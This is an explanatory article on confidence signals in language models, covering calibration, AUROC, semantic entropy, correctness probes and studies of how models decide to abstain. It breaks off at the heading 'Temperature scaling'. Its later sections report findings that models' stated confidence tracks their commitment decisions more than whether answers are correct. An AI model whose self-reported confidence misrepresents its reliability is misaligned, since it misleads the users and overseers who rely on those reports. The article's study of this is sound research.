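# Using a Model's Uncertainty Without Establishing Truth: Confidence Signals and Correctness in AI Systems

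## What a confidence signal says and what it leaves open

A confidence signal is any quantity, taken from an AI model or its outputs, that people read as how sure the model is of a particular output. It can be a percentage that a chatbot writes beside its answer, a probability that an image classifier computes for a diagnosis, or the share of repeated attempts in which a model gives the same result. Developers and users rely on such signals to decide which outputs to accept, which to check and which to pass to a person. Often they have nothing else to go on, as when a system attaches "95%" to an answer that nobody has checked.

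People read at least three different claims into a 95% confidence score on an answer. The truth claim is that the answer is true. The rate claim is that about 95 in 100 of all the answers the system marks 95% are correct. The ranking claim is that the answer is more likely to be correct than one the same system marked 60%. Each claim needs its own evidence, and it is easy to mistake one for another.

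Establishing that an answer is true takes evidence about its subject. For a drug dose, someone has to check the prescribing information. The rate claim, that answers with a given confidence mark are correct a certain share of the time, rests on a record of earlier answers with that mark that were later checked. The ranking claim also rests on a record of checked answers, but it requires only that correct answers generally received higher marks than incorrect ones, and the marks need not work as percentages. Neither record has to include the answer being considered, so a hospital can know both the rate and the ranking without having established whether that answer is true.

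### From a rate to a single case

The difficulty of applying a group's rate to a single case is much older than AI. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) illustrates it with the example of forecasting the chance that a woman called Alice will die within the next twelve months. The obvious method is to use the one-year death rate of a group she belongs to, but she belongs to many groups, such as those based on her age or her weight, and their death rates differ. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach called this the problem of the reference class in a 1949 passage quoted in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026).

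Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, applies the problem to algorithmic risk scores for people. A score may match the observed rate among women but not among people over seventy, and a woman of seventy-five belongs to both groups. The statistics don't determine which group's rate is the right one for her. Developers also can't make scores match the observed rate in every group unless the predictor is perfect, because the scores will fail in the group made up of the people it gets wrong.

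*A Unifying Perspective* replies that this is no real problem, since different prediction methods match frequencies on different sets of cases and one can choose a method that does so on the sets one cares about. That is sensible advice for a hospital choosing software, but the hospital still does not learn which patients the errors will affect. Similarly, a chatbot that is right 95% of the time when it reports 95% confidence on general-knowledge questions may not be on questions about tax law, so a user with a tax question needs to know which kind of questions the figure is based on.

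### Correctness is agreement with a reference

Any such record depends on someone having marked past answers right or wrong. In practice, an output counts as correct if it matches a reference answer, such as an exam key or the result of a later biopsy. Reference answers make it possible to count correct outputs, but when a reference answer is wrong, a correct output is marked as an error.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions from many academic fields. They accepted 668 items as released, repaired 1,143, and marked 689 as uncertain. On items whose question or answer they had changed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 14% on the old version and 52% on the new one. Its calibration error, the mismatch between its stated confidence and its results on a scale to 100, fell from 63 to 28. The comparison is imperfect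 because the team reworded some questions, which made the test somewhat different, and used frontier models' answers as one of its checks, which could bias the repairs toward answers that models tend to give. Even so, a good part of the model's apparent overconfidence seems to have come from errors in the exam.

Errors in benchmark labels tend to last. Benchmark makers freeze their labels at release, and later benchmarks copy them, mistakes included, according to Land and Bikel (2026) in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*. They compared the responses of 114 models across seven benchmarks, and some of the items they flagged had duplicate options or depended on a convention, so no single answer was defensible. Other labels were once correct but are now out of date. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) points out that researchers still use popular question sets whose answers nobody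 has systematically updated as the facts changed.

A reference answer can also be true but too short. A model asked for the capital of Australia may reply that it is Canberra and that the government chose the site in 1908, while the answer key contains only "Canberra". A grader who accepts nothing beyond the key will count the date as an error. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on 900 answers that a person had labelled for factual correctness. GPT-5.4 graded 300 of these, all from one small model. When the prompt asked for support from the reference, it flagged 110 answers that the human annotator had accepted and missed one that the annotator had rejected. When the prompt separated missing information from contradiction and falsehood, it wrongly flagged 20 and missed 13. The paper lists several well-known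 tests of uncertainty methods among those that grade by comparison with the key. A rate claim therefore describes agreement with a particular key, and its reliability depends on the quality of that key.

### Calibration, discrimination and the option not to answer

The rate claim and the ranking claim correspond to calibration and discrimination, which researchers measure separately. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers at that confidence that are correct. Discrimination is how well a signal ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. Researchers usually measure discrimination with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

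A confidence signal can be calibrated without being able to separate correct answers from errors. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) describes a model that assigns a confidence of 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its correct and incorrect answers all get the same score.

Real signals can come close to that extreme. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) tested small Qwen2.5 models on factual and mathematical questions and compared several signals on 842 test items, of which the models had answered 28% correctly. One signal was verbal confidence, which a model states in words or numbers when asked; here the model chose among five labels from "certain" to "no idea". After adjustment on labelled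 data, these scores differed from the observed share of correct answers by less than 4 percentage points on average. For agreement among ten sampled answers to the same question, the difference was about 7 points. But agreement was more useful for finding errors, scoring twice as high on the study's measure of how far accuracy differs between high-scoring and low-scoring answers. Verbal confidence looked well calibrated largely because it stayed near the overall success rate, and in nine of the ten combinations of model and task it never rose above 50%.

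Finding errors matters because a system does not have to answer every case. In selective prediction, a system answers only when its signal passes a threshold. Otherwise it abstains, either withholding the answer or referring the case to someone else. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) treats such a system as an ordinary classifier paired with a rule that accepts or rejects each prediction. Two figures describe its performance: coverage, which is the share of cases it answers, and selective risk, which is the error rate among those cases.

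A higher threshold generally lowers coverage, but it lowers selective risk only if the answers it removes are wrong more often than the ones it keeps. That depends on how well the signal discriminates between right and wrong answers. For this reason, *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) notes, researchers usually judge a signal meant for abstention or referral by its AUROC or a similar measure rather than by calibration error. *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (2026) calls selective prediction the most direct test of whether confidence carries information about individual items. The test keeps the high-confidence answers and checks whether accuracy rises. If the signal is uninformative, the system still abstains, but no more often on wrong answers than on right ones.

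Where to put the threshold depends on how much harm errors do and how much effort checks take. Even a low selective risk is an error rate for the accepted answers as a group, and philosophers disagree about whether a person may act on that rate without knowing that the particular answer is true.

### Chance and ignorance

The same number can describe different situations. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare a coin toss with the question whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili might put both at 50%. Further study won't help anyone predict a fair coin toss, but a dictionary will show that *kichwa* means head. Researchers call uncertainty that comes from chance in the world aleatoric, and uncertainty that comes from the ignorance of a person or model epistemic. Hüllermeier and Waegeman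 also borrow an example from weather forecasting, in which a forecaster can be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or can put it at 20% on so little data that the estimate is unreliable.

If someone has to decide immediately, the source of the uncertainty may make no difference, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman grant. It matters when the decision can wait, because a doctor with time to order a test or ask a colleague can reduce uncertainty that comes from ignorance but not uncertainty that comes from chance. Many questions people ask language models already have answers in a book or database. When a model's confidence on such a question is 80%, the remaining uncertainty mostly reflects ignorance, which someone could remove by looking up the answer.

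The coin example makes the distinction look sharper than it is. Two diseases may seem to overlap at random on one blood measurement but separate cleanly when a laboratory adds another, in which case the apparent chance was missing information. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, make a similar point about conversation: a vague question leaves a chatbot with uncertainty that looks irreducible until it asks the user what they meant. They also find that the formal definitions contradict each other. Suppose a model has narrowed the possibilities to two: an event is certain to happen, or it is certain not to. Researchers who define ignorance as disagreement among the remaining possibilities say it is at its maximum here, while those who define it by how many possibilities remain say it is close to zero.

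More data does not always reduce a model's ignorance either. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves this with a small construction in which a hidden switch is set to 0 or 1. All the training examples come from a region where the labels are coin flips unrelated to the switch, but the question concerns a different region, where the label equals the switch. Even a million more examples from the first region would not help the model answer, whereas a single example from the second would reveal the switch. Young divides ignorance into a part that more of the same data removes and a part that only data from elsewhere can remove. Looking up an unchecked answer provides data from elsewhere, which is one reason it can succeed where more training of the same kind would not.

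Uncertainty of either kind is also distinct from error. A model that learned a false date from many copies of the same mistake may have little uncertainty about it. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) advises researchers to treat a model's uncertainty as separate from its performance, and to evaluate it against something outside the model.

### Three systems with the same answers

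For example, suppose systems A, B and C give the same answers to 1,000 questions, and 800 of the answers are correct. Only their confidence signals differ. B and C split the answers into the same two halves, but B gives the halves different confidence scores than C does.

| System | Stated confidence | Answers at that confidence | Correct among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 1,000 | 800 |
| B | 95% | 500 | 475 |
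| B | 65% | 500 | 325 |
| C | 99% | 500 | 475 |
| C | 92% | 500 | 325 |

A is calibrated, but its confidence doesn't separate the answers more likely to be right from those less likely to be, so someone with time to check only a few dozen would have to choose them at random. C separates them exactly as well as B, so a checker would know which half to start with, but it is miscalibrated. Its confidence scores are too high in both halves, and far too high in the less accurate half. A reader who trusted the 92% might not check anything.

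B is calibrated and also sorts answers by how likely they are to be correct, and standard scores can measure its advantage over the other two signals. But neither property identifies B's confident errors, the incorrect outputs to which it gives high confidence. Of the 500 answers that B marks 95%, 25 are wrong. They have the same confidence score as the 475 correct answers, so someone would have to look at the questions themselves to find them.

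## How confidence signals are produced and what each one measures

Developers can get a confidence score for a language model's answer in several ways. They can calculate it from the probabilities the model computes as it writes, compare several answers to the same question, ask the model how sure it is, or train a second program to spot likely errors from the model's internal activity. These methods use different information, so the same answer can get a high score from one and a low score from another.

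| Signal | What goes in | Access to the model | Labelled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability confidence | Probabilities of the tokens in one answer | Output probabilities | Not needed |
| Agreement among samples | Several answers to the same question | Text only | Not needed |
| Semantic entropy | Several answers, grouped by meaning | Text only; output probabilities for one version | Not needed |
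| Verbal confidence | The model's rating of its own answer | Text only | Not needed |
| Self-check | Probability of "True" when the model judges its answer | Output probabilities | Not needed, though a few examples help |
| Correctness probe | Activations inside the model | Internals | Needed to train the probe |

The last column lists only what is needed to produce a score. Testing how well any score works requires labelled answers.

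### Probabilities of the answer's tokens

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax formula turns these logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{L(y,x)}}{\sum_z e^{L(z,x)}}$$

Here *x* is the text so far, *L(y,x)* is the logit of token *y*, and the sum runs over all tokens *z* in the vocabulary. Suppose a model must answer a multiple-choice question with one letter, and the logits of A, B, C and D are 4, 2, 1 and 1. If we ignore all other tokens, softmax gives A 81%, B 11%, and C and D 4% each. If the model answers A, its log-probability confidence is 81%.

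The 81% is the chance that the model writes A at this point if it picks tokens at random according to its own probabilities. It does not measure how often A is right in such cases. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2025), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, tested 15 models fine-tuned for chat and found that their probabilities were consistently miscalibrated. In the 2024 version of the study, which used 14 models and about 600,000 prompts from five multiple-choice tests, the miscalibration was usually overconfidence, and more accurate models were not better calibrated.

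The same probabilities were still useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC ranged from 0.52 for Falcon 7B, which answered 29% of the questions correctly, to 0.86 for GPT-4 Turbo, which answered 87% correctly. Most of the models, like system C in the earlier example, were overconfident but had scores that still helped to rank their answers. Plaut and colleagues also used 20 labelled questions to choose a threshold below which a model would abstain. This improved results substantially under a scoring rule that took off one or two points for each wrong answer and none for abstaining.

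Across the 14 models, AUROC rose with accuracy (a correlation of 0.83), so the team expected it to improve further in more capable models. But the trend has clear exceptions. For example, SOLAR 10.7B answered 67% of questions correctly with an AUROC of 0.60, while Llama 3 8B answered 59% correctly with an AUROC of 0.71. All 14 models date from 2024 or earlier and answered without reasoning first.

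The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so longer answers tend to score lower. Ten tokens at 90% each give an answer only 35%. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) compares two standard scores. The first adds up the logarithms of the token probabilities, which is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities and so penalises length. The second divides that sum by the number of tokens, which brings the example back to 90%. The plain sum was often the better guide to correctness in Phalod's tests of small models, even though averaging seems fairer to long answers.

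Neither score accounts for the many ways to word the same answer. A model asked for the capital of France can write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". The model's confidence in Paris would be the sum of all three probabilities, but a score based on one sentence falls as the other two become more likely.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, avoided the problem by listing the possible answers with letters, so that each answer was a single token. In this format their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated on a wide range of questions. Calibration got worse when they replaced one option with "none of the above". For tasks with a fixed set of labels, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, make a related correction by dividing the probability of the chosen label by the total probability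 of all permitted labels. This raised AUROC by as much as 33% compared with the raw probability, but the correction can't be applied to open questions, which have no fixed set of labels.

### Agreement among samples and semantic entropy

Another way around the wording problem is to ask the model the same question several times and group the answers by meaning. The answers can differ because models usually pick each token partly at random. The simplest confidence score is the share of answers in the largest group.

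Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed a version of this idea that many later studies use as a baseline. Their target was what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change for no good reason when the model tries again. The method has three steps. First, the model answers the question ten times. A program then groups the answers by meaning, putting two answers in one group if each entails the other, that is, if the truth of either one would guarantee the truth of the other. Finally, the program computes the entropy of the groups, a standard measure of spread:

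$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

where *p_k* is the share of answers in group *k*.

Suppose the question is when the Suez Canal opened, and the ten answers are all worded differently. Seven say 1869, two say 1859 and one says 1896. The shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so the entropy is 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if all ten had different meanings. A program that compared wordings would count ten different answers and report 2.30, even though seven of them agree.

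Entropy also depends on how the minority answers are spread. If the other three samples had all been 1859, agreement would still be 70% but the entropy would drop to 0.61. If they had been three different years, the entropy would be 0.94.

Counting answers in this way requires only the model's text. Another version of semantic entropy weights each group by the probabilities the model gave to the answers in it, so it needs those probabilities too. The two versions performed similarly in Farquhar and colleagues' tests. For long passages, the researchers had a language model split the text into separate claims and write questions that each claim would answer. They then measured how much new answers to those questions varied.

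Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 for detecting wrong answers across 30 combinations of models and tasks, compared with 0.69 for an entropy measure that ignored meaning. Semantic entropy needed no labelled examples, but it can't detect an error that the model repeats in every sample, because the entropy is then zero.

The grouping step takes judgment, and mistakes in it distort the score. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) notes that merging different meanings makes a model look too certain, while splitting paraphrases makes it look too uncertain. Farquhar and colleagues give an example of wrongly split answers. A model asked when a television service launched sometimes gave the full date and sometimes only the year. The program treated these as different meanings and flagged a correct answer.

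The order of comparison can also affect the groups. The usual algorithm, described in *Nonparametric Inference on Unlabeled Histograms* (2025), takes the answers one at a time and compares each with one member of every existing group. An answer that matches none of them starts a new group.

*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared automatic groupings of answers with a human rater's and found that they agreed on about four in five pairs. Grouping by mutual entailment and grouping by numerical similarity between texts did about equally well. *Anchor and Check* (2026) compared entailment with simple text matching on two sets of trivia-style questions with short answers. Every agreement-based method had an AUROC 1.1 to 2.6 points lower with entailment than with text matching, and in an audit, 8% of the pairs merged by entailment clearly did not belong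 together.

Some researchers no longer sort answers into all-or-nothing groups. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) describes kernel language entropy, which uses degrees of similarity between answers and can therefore account for answers that are related but not equivalent.

### Why agreement can match accuracy

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) found that an answer a base model gives in, say, 70% of samples is right roughly 70% of the time, though there is no obvious reason why it should be. Base models have learned to predict the next token in large amounts of text but have had no further training as assistants. The researchers sampled 50 answers per question, used another language model or simple text rules to reduce each to a short form, and compared the share of the most common answer with how often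 that answer was correct.

Their explanation starts from how base models are trained, which penalises a model for giving low probability to the text that comes next. Suppose that on some set of questions a model puts 70% of its probability on its top answer, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Shifting some probability away from the top answer on all those questions would reduce the penalty. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would help. They then assume that training finds any such improvement that is easy to learn. This assumption is plausible, but they can prove only weaker forms of it.

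An adjustment is easy to learn only if the model can predict from the question alone how likely it is to give each answer. The team tested predictions that follow from this in more than 650 evaluations on trivia and mathematics. Base models that answered immediately were nearly always well calibrated, even those with under a billion parameters, and answering in a word or a full sentence made little difference.

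Base models that reasoned step by step through mathematics problems were underconfident. On school-level problems, their most common answer was almost always right, but often only modestly more common than the alternatives. A model reasoning this way usually can't predict its final answer before working through the problem, so the mechanism fails. The team also checked this by training small add-ons to predict a model's answers directly from the question. The more easily an add-on learned to do this, the better calibrated the underlying model was.

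Later training often undoes the match between confidence and accuracy. Instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow requests, were mostly overconfident. The type of training seems to matter. In one family based on Mistral 7B, a version trained to imitate example responses stayed fairly well calibrated, but further training on preferences between pairs of responses made its calibration much worse. Unlike preference training, imitation uses the same kind of penalty as the original training. Most people use models that have had some preference training, so seven matching answers out of ten may not mean a 70% chance of being right.

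### Asking the model

Verbal confidence is the easiest signal to get, since any chatbot can give a rating when asked, even if its developer does not reveal token probabilities.

It is less clear what the rating is based on. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes two possibilities. The rating could restate the token probabilities that produced the answer, or it could come from a separate evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. Recent research on models' internals supports something closer to the second. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) summarises this research as showing that a model computes the rating while producing the answer, stores it at positions next to the answer and retrieves it when someone asks for it. The stored information explains differences in ratings that token probabilities do not.

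A separate evaluation can still be inaccurate. The same paper reports that verbal ratings were close to chance on questions where classifiers using the model's activations reached AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.8. The model's activations contained information about its likely errors that the ratings did not reflect.

In a self-check, the model judges its own answer, and the developer reads a probability rather than the written reply. Kadavath and colleagues introduced this method as P(True). After the model answers a question, a second prompt shows it the question and answer and asks whether the answer is true. The score is the probability of the token "True". They found that the check worked better when the prompt also showed several other answers the model had given to the question. Worked examples in the prompt also helped, mainly with calibration rather than ranking.

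Later versions usually divide the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", so that other tokens do not affect the score. Xie and colleagues tested this formula on five open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, using mathematics, trivia and reading questions. AUROCs ranged from 0.69 to 0.86. Calibration was much poorer. In the worst case, Gemma 3 4B on trivia, the scores differed from the actual success rate by an average of 41 percentage points.

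Whether the extra step is worthwhile depends on the task. Phalod compared self-checks with the length-averaged probability of the answer. On a set of school science questions, the self-check raised the AUROC of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.89. On questions built around popular misconceptions, the gain was much smaller, and TinyLlama's AUROC fell from 0.56 to 0.36, which means its self-check tended to give wrong answers higher scores than right ones. One plausible reason is that a misconception the model has learned affects the check as well as the answer. Phalod's experiments don't isolate that cause, and some of the small models also gave quite different scores when the wording of the check changed.

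### Correctness probes

A probe uses the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes text, instead of its output. Researchers run the model on questions with known answers, save the activations at a chosen layer and token, and mark each of the model's answers right or wrong. They then train a small classifier to predict those marks from the activations. In the simplest case, the classifier multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability that the answer is right. The trained probe can then score new answers when the correct ones aren't known.

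Kadavath and colleagues trained an early relative of these probes, called P(IK), for "I know". Before the model wrote anything, P(IK) estimated the chance that the model would answer the question correctly. After training on trivia, it could partly distinguish the mathematics and coding questions the model would get right from those it would get wrong, but its estimates were badly off on those tasks.

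*No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results with simpler probes on models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. The probes read the activations after the question and before the first token of the answer. Probes trained on general trivia also predicted which questions the models would answer correctly in other factual question sets, and were better predictors than the models' stated confidence.

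The main doubt about probes is how well they work on new material. In Farquhar and colleagues' comparison, a probe lost accuracy when its training questions came from a different dataset than the test questions. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) tried to fix this by balancing the training answers so that a probe could not succeed by learning which answers look wrong regardless of the question. The improved probes, trained only on trivia, reached AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.74 on one new dataset and 0.57 to 0.68 on another. These scores are better than chance, but a user relying on a probe at the lower end would miss many errors.

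Long reasoning also causes a problem for probes. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) tested them on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, with its reasoning effort set to high. A simple weighted-sum probe had an AUROC of 0.64 and a small neural network reached 0.76, so some of the information was still there in a form that a weighted sum misses. The neural network did worse than the simple probe on a related task, predicting the share of attempts that would succeed.

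### Whether models use their own confidence

All these methods extract a score for people to use. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) examines whether models also use such information. Its four-phase experiment studied models' decisions to abstain, using 1,000 factual questions with four options each.

In the first phase, models had to pick an answer, and the researchers recorded log-probability and verbal confidence. The second phase repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest was 69%, up from 64% on the full set. Its confidence in the first phase predicted where it would abstain, and this effect was about ten times as large as that of question difficulty, the availability of relevant source material or the wording of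 the question. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%.

This correlation doesn't show whether confidence causes the decision, so in the third phase the team tested this by changing the model's activations. They recorded the activations of Gemma 3 27B on 25 questions with high confidence and 25 with low confidence, and took the difference between the two averages. They then added this difference to the model's activations on new questions, or subtracted it, a method called activation steering. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions when the team steered it strongly toward low confidence, and on 7.0% when they steered it strongly toward high confidence. As the model answered more questions, its accuracy on those it answered fell from 59% to 54%.

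The researchers attribute 67% of the steering effect to a shift of confidence between the real options and the abstention option, and 26% to a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision. The first figure is hard to interpret because the model abstains when the abstention option has the highest probability, and that probability is also part of the confidence measure. Some of the link between confidence and abstention therefore comes from how the researchers defined confidence. The steering vector has a similar weakness, since they picked its 50 questions partly by the probability of abstaining.

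The second and fourth phases do not have this problem, because the researchers used confidence from the first phase, when models could not yet abstain. In the fourth phase, they told models to answer only if their confidence was above a threshold, which varied from 0 to 100%. Models abstained more as the threshold rose, and at any given threshold they abstained more on questions where their earlier confidence had been low. They did not follow the instruction exactly. When GPT-4o's confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time at a threshold of only 46%. Gemma barely reacted to the original instruction, so the researchers tried 20 rewordings and kept one that worked.

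Together, the phases provide good evidence that these models use something like confidence when they abstain. Puzzlingly, verbal confidence helped to predict abstention in all four models even after the researchers had accounted for log-probability confidence, although it was the worse of the two at separating right answers from wrong ones.

### Commitment and correctness

In a follow-up study, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) examined that puzzle in four models that answered without reasoning first: Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B. Each model answered a multiple-choice question. In a separate prompt, it saw its answer and rated its confidence in it, either on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain" or as a number from 0 to 100. In a third prompt, it then chose whether to commit, which would send the answer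 to a user, or to abstain.

Kumaran tested models on two question sets, for eight combinations of model and question set. Log-probability confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.53 to 0.65 for the ten-step verbal scale and 0.51 to 0.68 for numerical ratings. On one question set, Gemma 4 rated nearly every answer 100.

Verbal confidence predicted whether the model would commit to an answer or abstain considerably better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. Kumaran measures this difference with the decision–truth gap, which is the AUROC for predicting the decision minus the AUROC for predicting correctness. For the ten-step scale, the gap was positive in all eight combinations, with a median of 0.13. For log-probability confidence, the median was about 0.02.

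The gap alone doesn't show that verbal confidence measures anything other than correctness. Suppose a model rates 100 answers at 80% and gets 80 of them right, rates another 100 at 60% and gets 60 right, and abstains whenever its rating is 60%. These ratings are perfectly calibrated, and they predict abstention with an AUROC of 1 because the model bases its decision on them. But they separate right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.62. The gap of 0.38 is larger than any Kumaran observed, and it comes entirely from applying a threshold to a calibrated estimate of correctness.

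To test this explanation, Kumaran used log-probability confidence as a stand-in for the evidence behind each answer. He predicted each verbal rating from it with a regression and analyzed only the residual, which is the actual rating minus the predicted one. Kumaran argues that if verbal confidence is just a noisy estimate of correctness, the residual should be noise and predict neither correctness nor the decision. If the ratings also contain a separate tendency to commit, the residual should predict the decision but not correctness.

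The results fit the second account. The residual predicted abstention in all eight combinations, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median AUROC for correctness was 0.49, no better than chance. In the reverse analysis, the part of log-probability confidence that verbal ratings could not explain still predicted both correctness (0.69) and abstention (0.63).

Kumaran's prediction for the threshold account holds only if the noise enters when the model writes down its rating. If the model instead forms one noisy estimate and uses it for both the rating and the decision, the noise would push some answers below the threshold, and the residual would predict abstention under the threshold account too. So the analysis doesn't show whether models have a distinct tendency to commit or a flawed estimate that they use twice. The distinction matters little to someone reading verbal ratings, because in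 both cases part of the rating goes along with the model's decision and has little to do with whether the answer is right.

Kumaran trained two probes on Gemma 4's activations just after it had answered, before any mention of abstaining. The probe that predicted whether the answer was correct reached an AUROC of 0.66, while the one that predicted whether the model would later commit or abstain reached 0.94. The two probes relied on almost unrelated activation patterns. Kumaran also took the activation pattern for verbal confidence and removed the part it shared with log-probability confidence. Steering the model along the remaining pattern changed how often it abstained.

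Before the model had seen the answer options, the probe for correctness was close to chance, at 0.53. Success on a multiple-choice test depends partly on how tempting the wrong options are, and the activations at that point could not yet reflect those options. The result therefore need not conflict with the successful question-only probes of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues.

The pattern also held when Kumaran removed a warning to be careful from the third prompt, and in four models that reason before answering. In the reasoning models, verbal confidence had a positive gap in 15 of 16 combinations, but log-probability confidence lost much of its advantage. By the end of a long chain of reasoning, a model has usually settled on an answer, so the probability of the final token is close to 1 whether or not the reasoning was sound. Verbal confidence predicted correctness better in four of the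 seven combinations where Kumaran could compare the two. For reasoning models, it may therefore be the best signal available from a single answer, even though it tracks the model's decisions more closely than it tracks correctness.

A signal can control behaviour while tracking the truth poorly. A thermostat with a faulty sensor still controls the heating, because the boiler responds to the reading, whatever the temperature of the room. Similarly, a model's decision to abstain depends on its internal state, and changing that state changes the decision. Whether the answer is correct depends on the world, and the internal state tracks correctness only as well as training has made it. Kumaran suggests that training may reward models for sounding suitably cautious without checking that the answers they are cautious about are the incorrect ones, though the experiments did not test this.

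The link to correctness was weak. All four models abstained more often on wrong answers than on right ones in both tests. On the factual questions, GPT-4o withheld 85% of its wrong answers and 65% of its right ones.

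## Calibration: what matching frequencies proves and what it does not

However a developer obtains a confidence score, the test of its percentages is the same. A signal is perfectly calibrated if, among all the answers with confidence *p*, a share *p* is correct, for every value of *p* that the signal takes:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

The vertical bar means "given that". The probability on the left refers to a population of cases, such as all the questions that users send to a chatbot in a year. The same signal can therefore be calibrated for one population and badly miscalibrated for another.

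### Reliability diagrams and calibration error

A score like 81.37% may occur only once in a finite record, so researchers group answers with similar scores into bins, such as ten bins that are each 10 percentage points wide. For each bin, they calculate the average confidence and the share of correct answers. A reliability diagram plots the share correct against the average confidence. The points lie along the diagonal if the signal is calibrated and below it if the signal is overconfident. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) warns that the diagram does not show how many answers each bin holds. A point far from the diagonal could therefore represent a few answers or thousands.

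Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number by averaging the gaps, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\left|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\right|$$

Here *n* is the total number of answers, and bin *m* holds *n_m* of them, with average confidence conf_*m* and a fraction acc_*m* correct. Systems A and B from the earlier example have an ECE of zero. System C gives half its answers 99% confidence, and 95% of those are correct. It gives the other half 92% confidence, and 65% of those are correct. The gaps are 4 and 27 points, so its ECE is their average, 15.5 points.

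The ECE depends on the number of bins. Suppose another system assigns 91% confidence to 500 answers, of which 99% are correct, and 99% confidence to another 500, of which 91% are correct. With ten equal-width bins, all 1,000 answers fall into the top bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 95%. The ECE is therefore zero, even though the system is more confident in the group with more errors. With twenty bins, the two groups fall into separate bins and the ECE is 8 percentage points.

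Very narrow bins inflate the measured calibration error. If a perfectly calibrated system gives every answer 80% confidence and a researcher puts each answer in its own bin, each correct answer shows a gap of 20 points and each wrong one 80, for an average of 32. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) describes this trade-off, in which more bins give more detail but only if there are enough answers to fill them.

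The choice of bins matters for current models too. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked several models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The same answers and ratings gave GPT-5.2 an ECE of 8.2 points with ten bins of equal width, 10.2 with twenty, and 5.1 with ten bins that each held the same number of answers. Models gave a few round numbers most of the time, so a small shift in a bin's edge could move a large share of the answers into a different bin. For such ratings, accuracy at each common value is more informative than a binned score. Across three question sets, GPT-5.2 was right on 85% of the answers it rated 95, and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 79% of those it rated 100.

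For scores that vary continuously, no method of estimating calibration error works for every possible model, however large the record. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, restate this known result and propose a measure without bins. They sort the answers by confidence and subtract each answer's confidence from 1 if it is right or from 0 if it is wrong. They multiply the differences of neighbouring answers and average the products. If the signal is calibrated, positive and negative products cancel out. If confidence is too high in some range, neighbouring differences there tend to both be negative, which makes their products positive. On average the measure never exceeds the true squared calibration error, but it can miss miscalibration that changes direction from one answer to the next.

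### Temperature scaling

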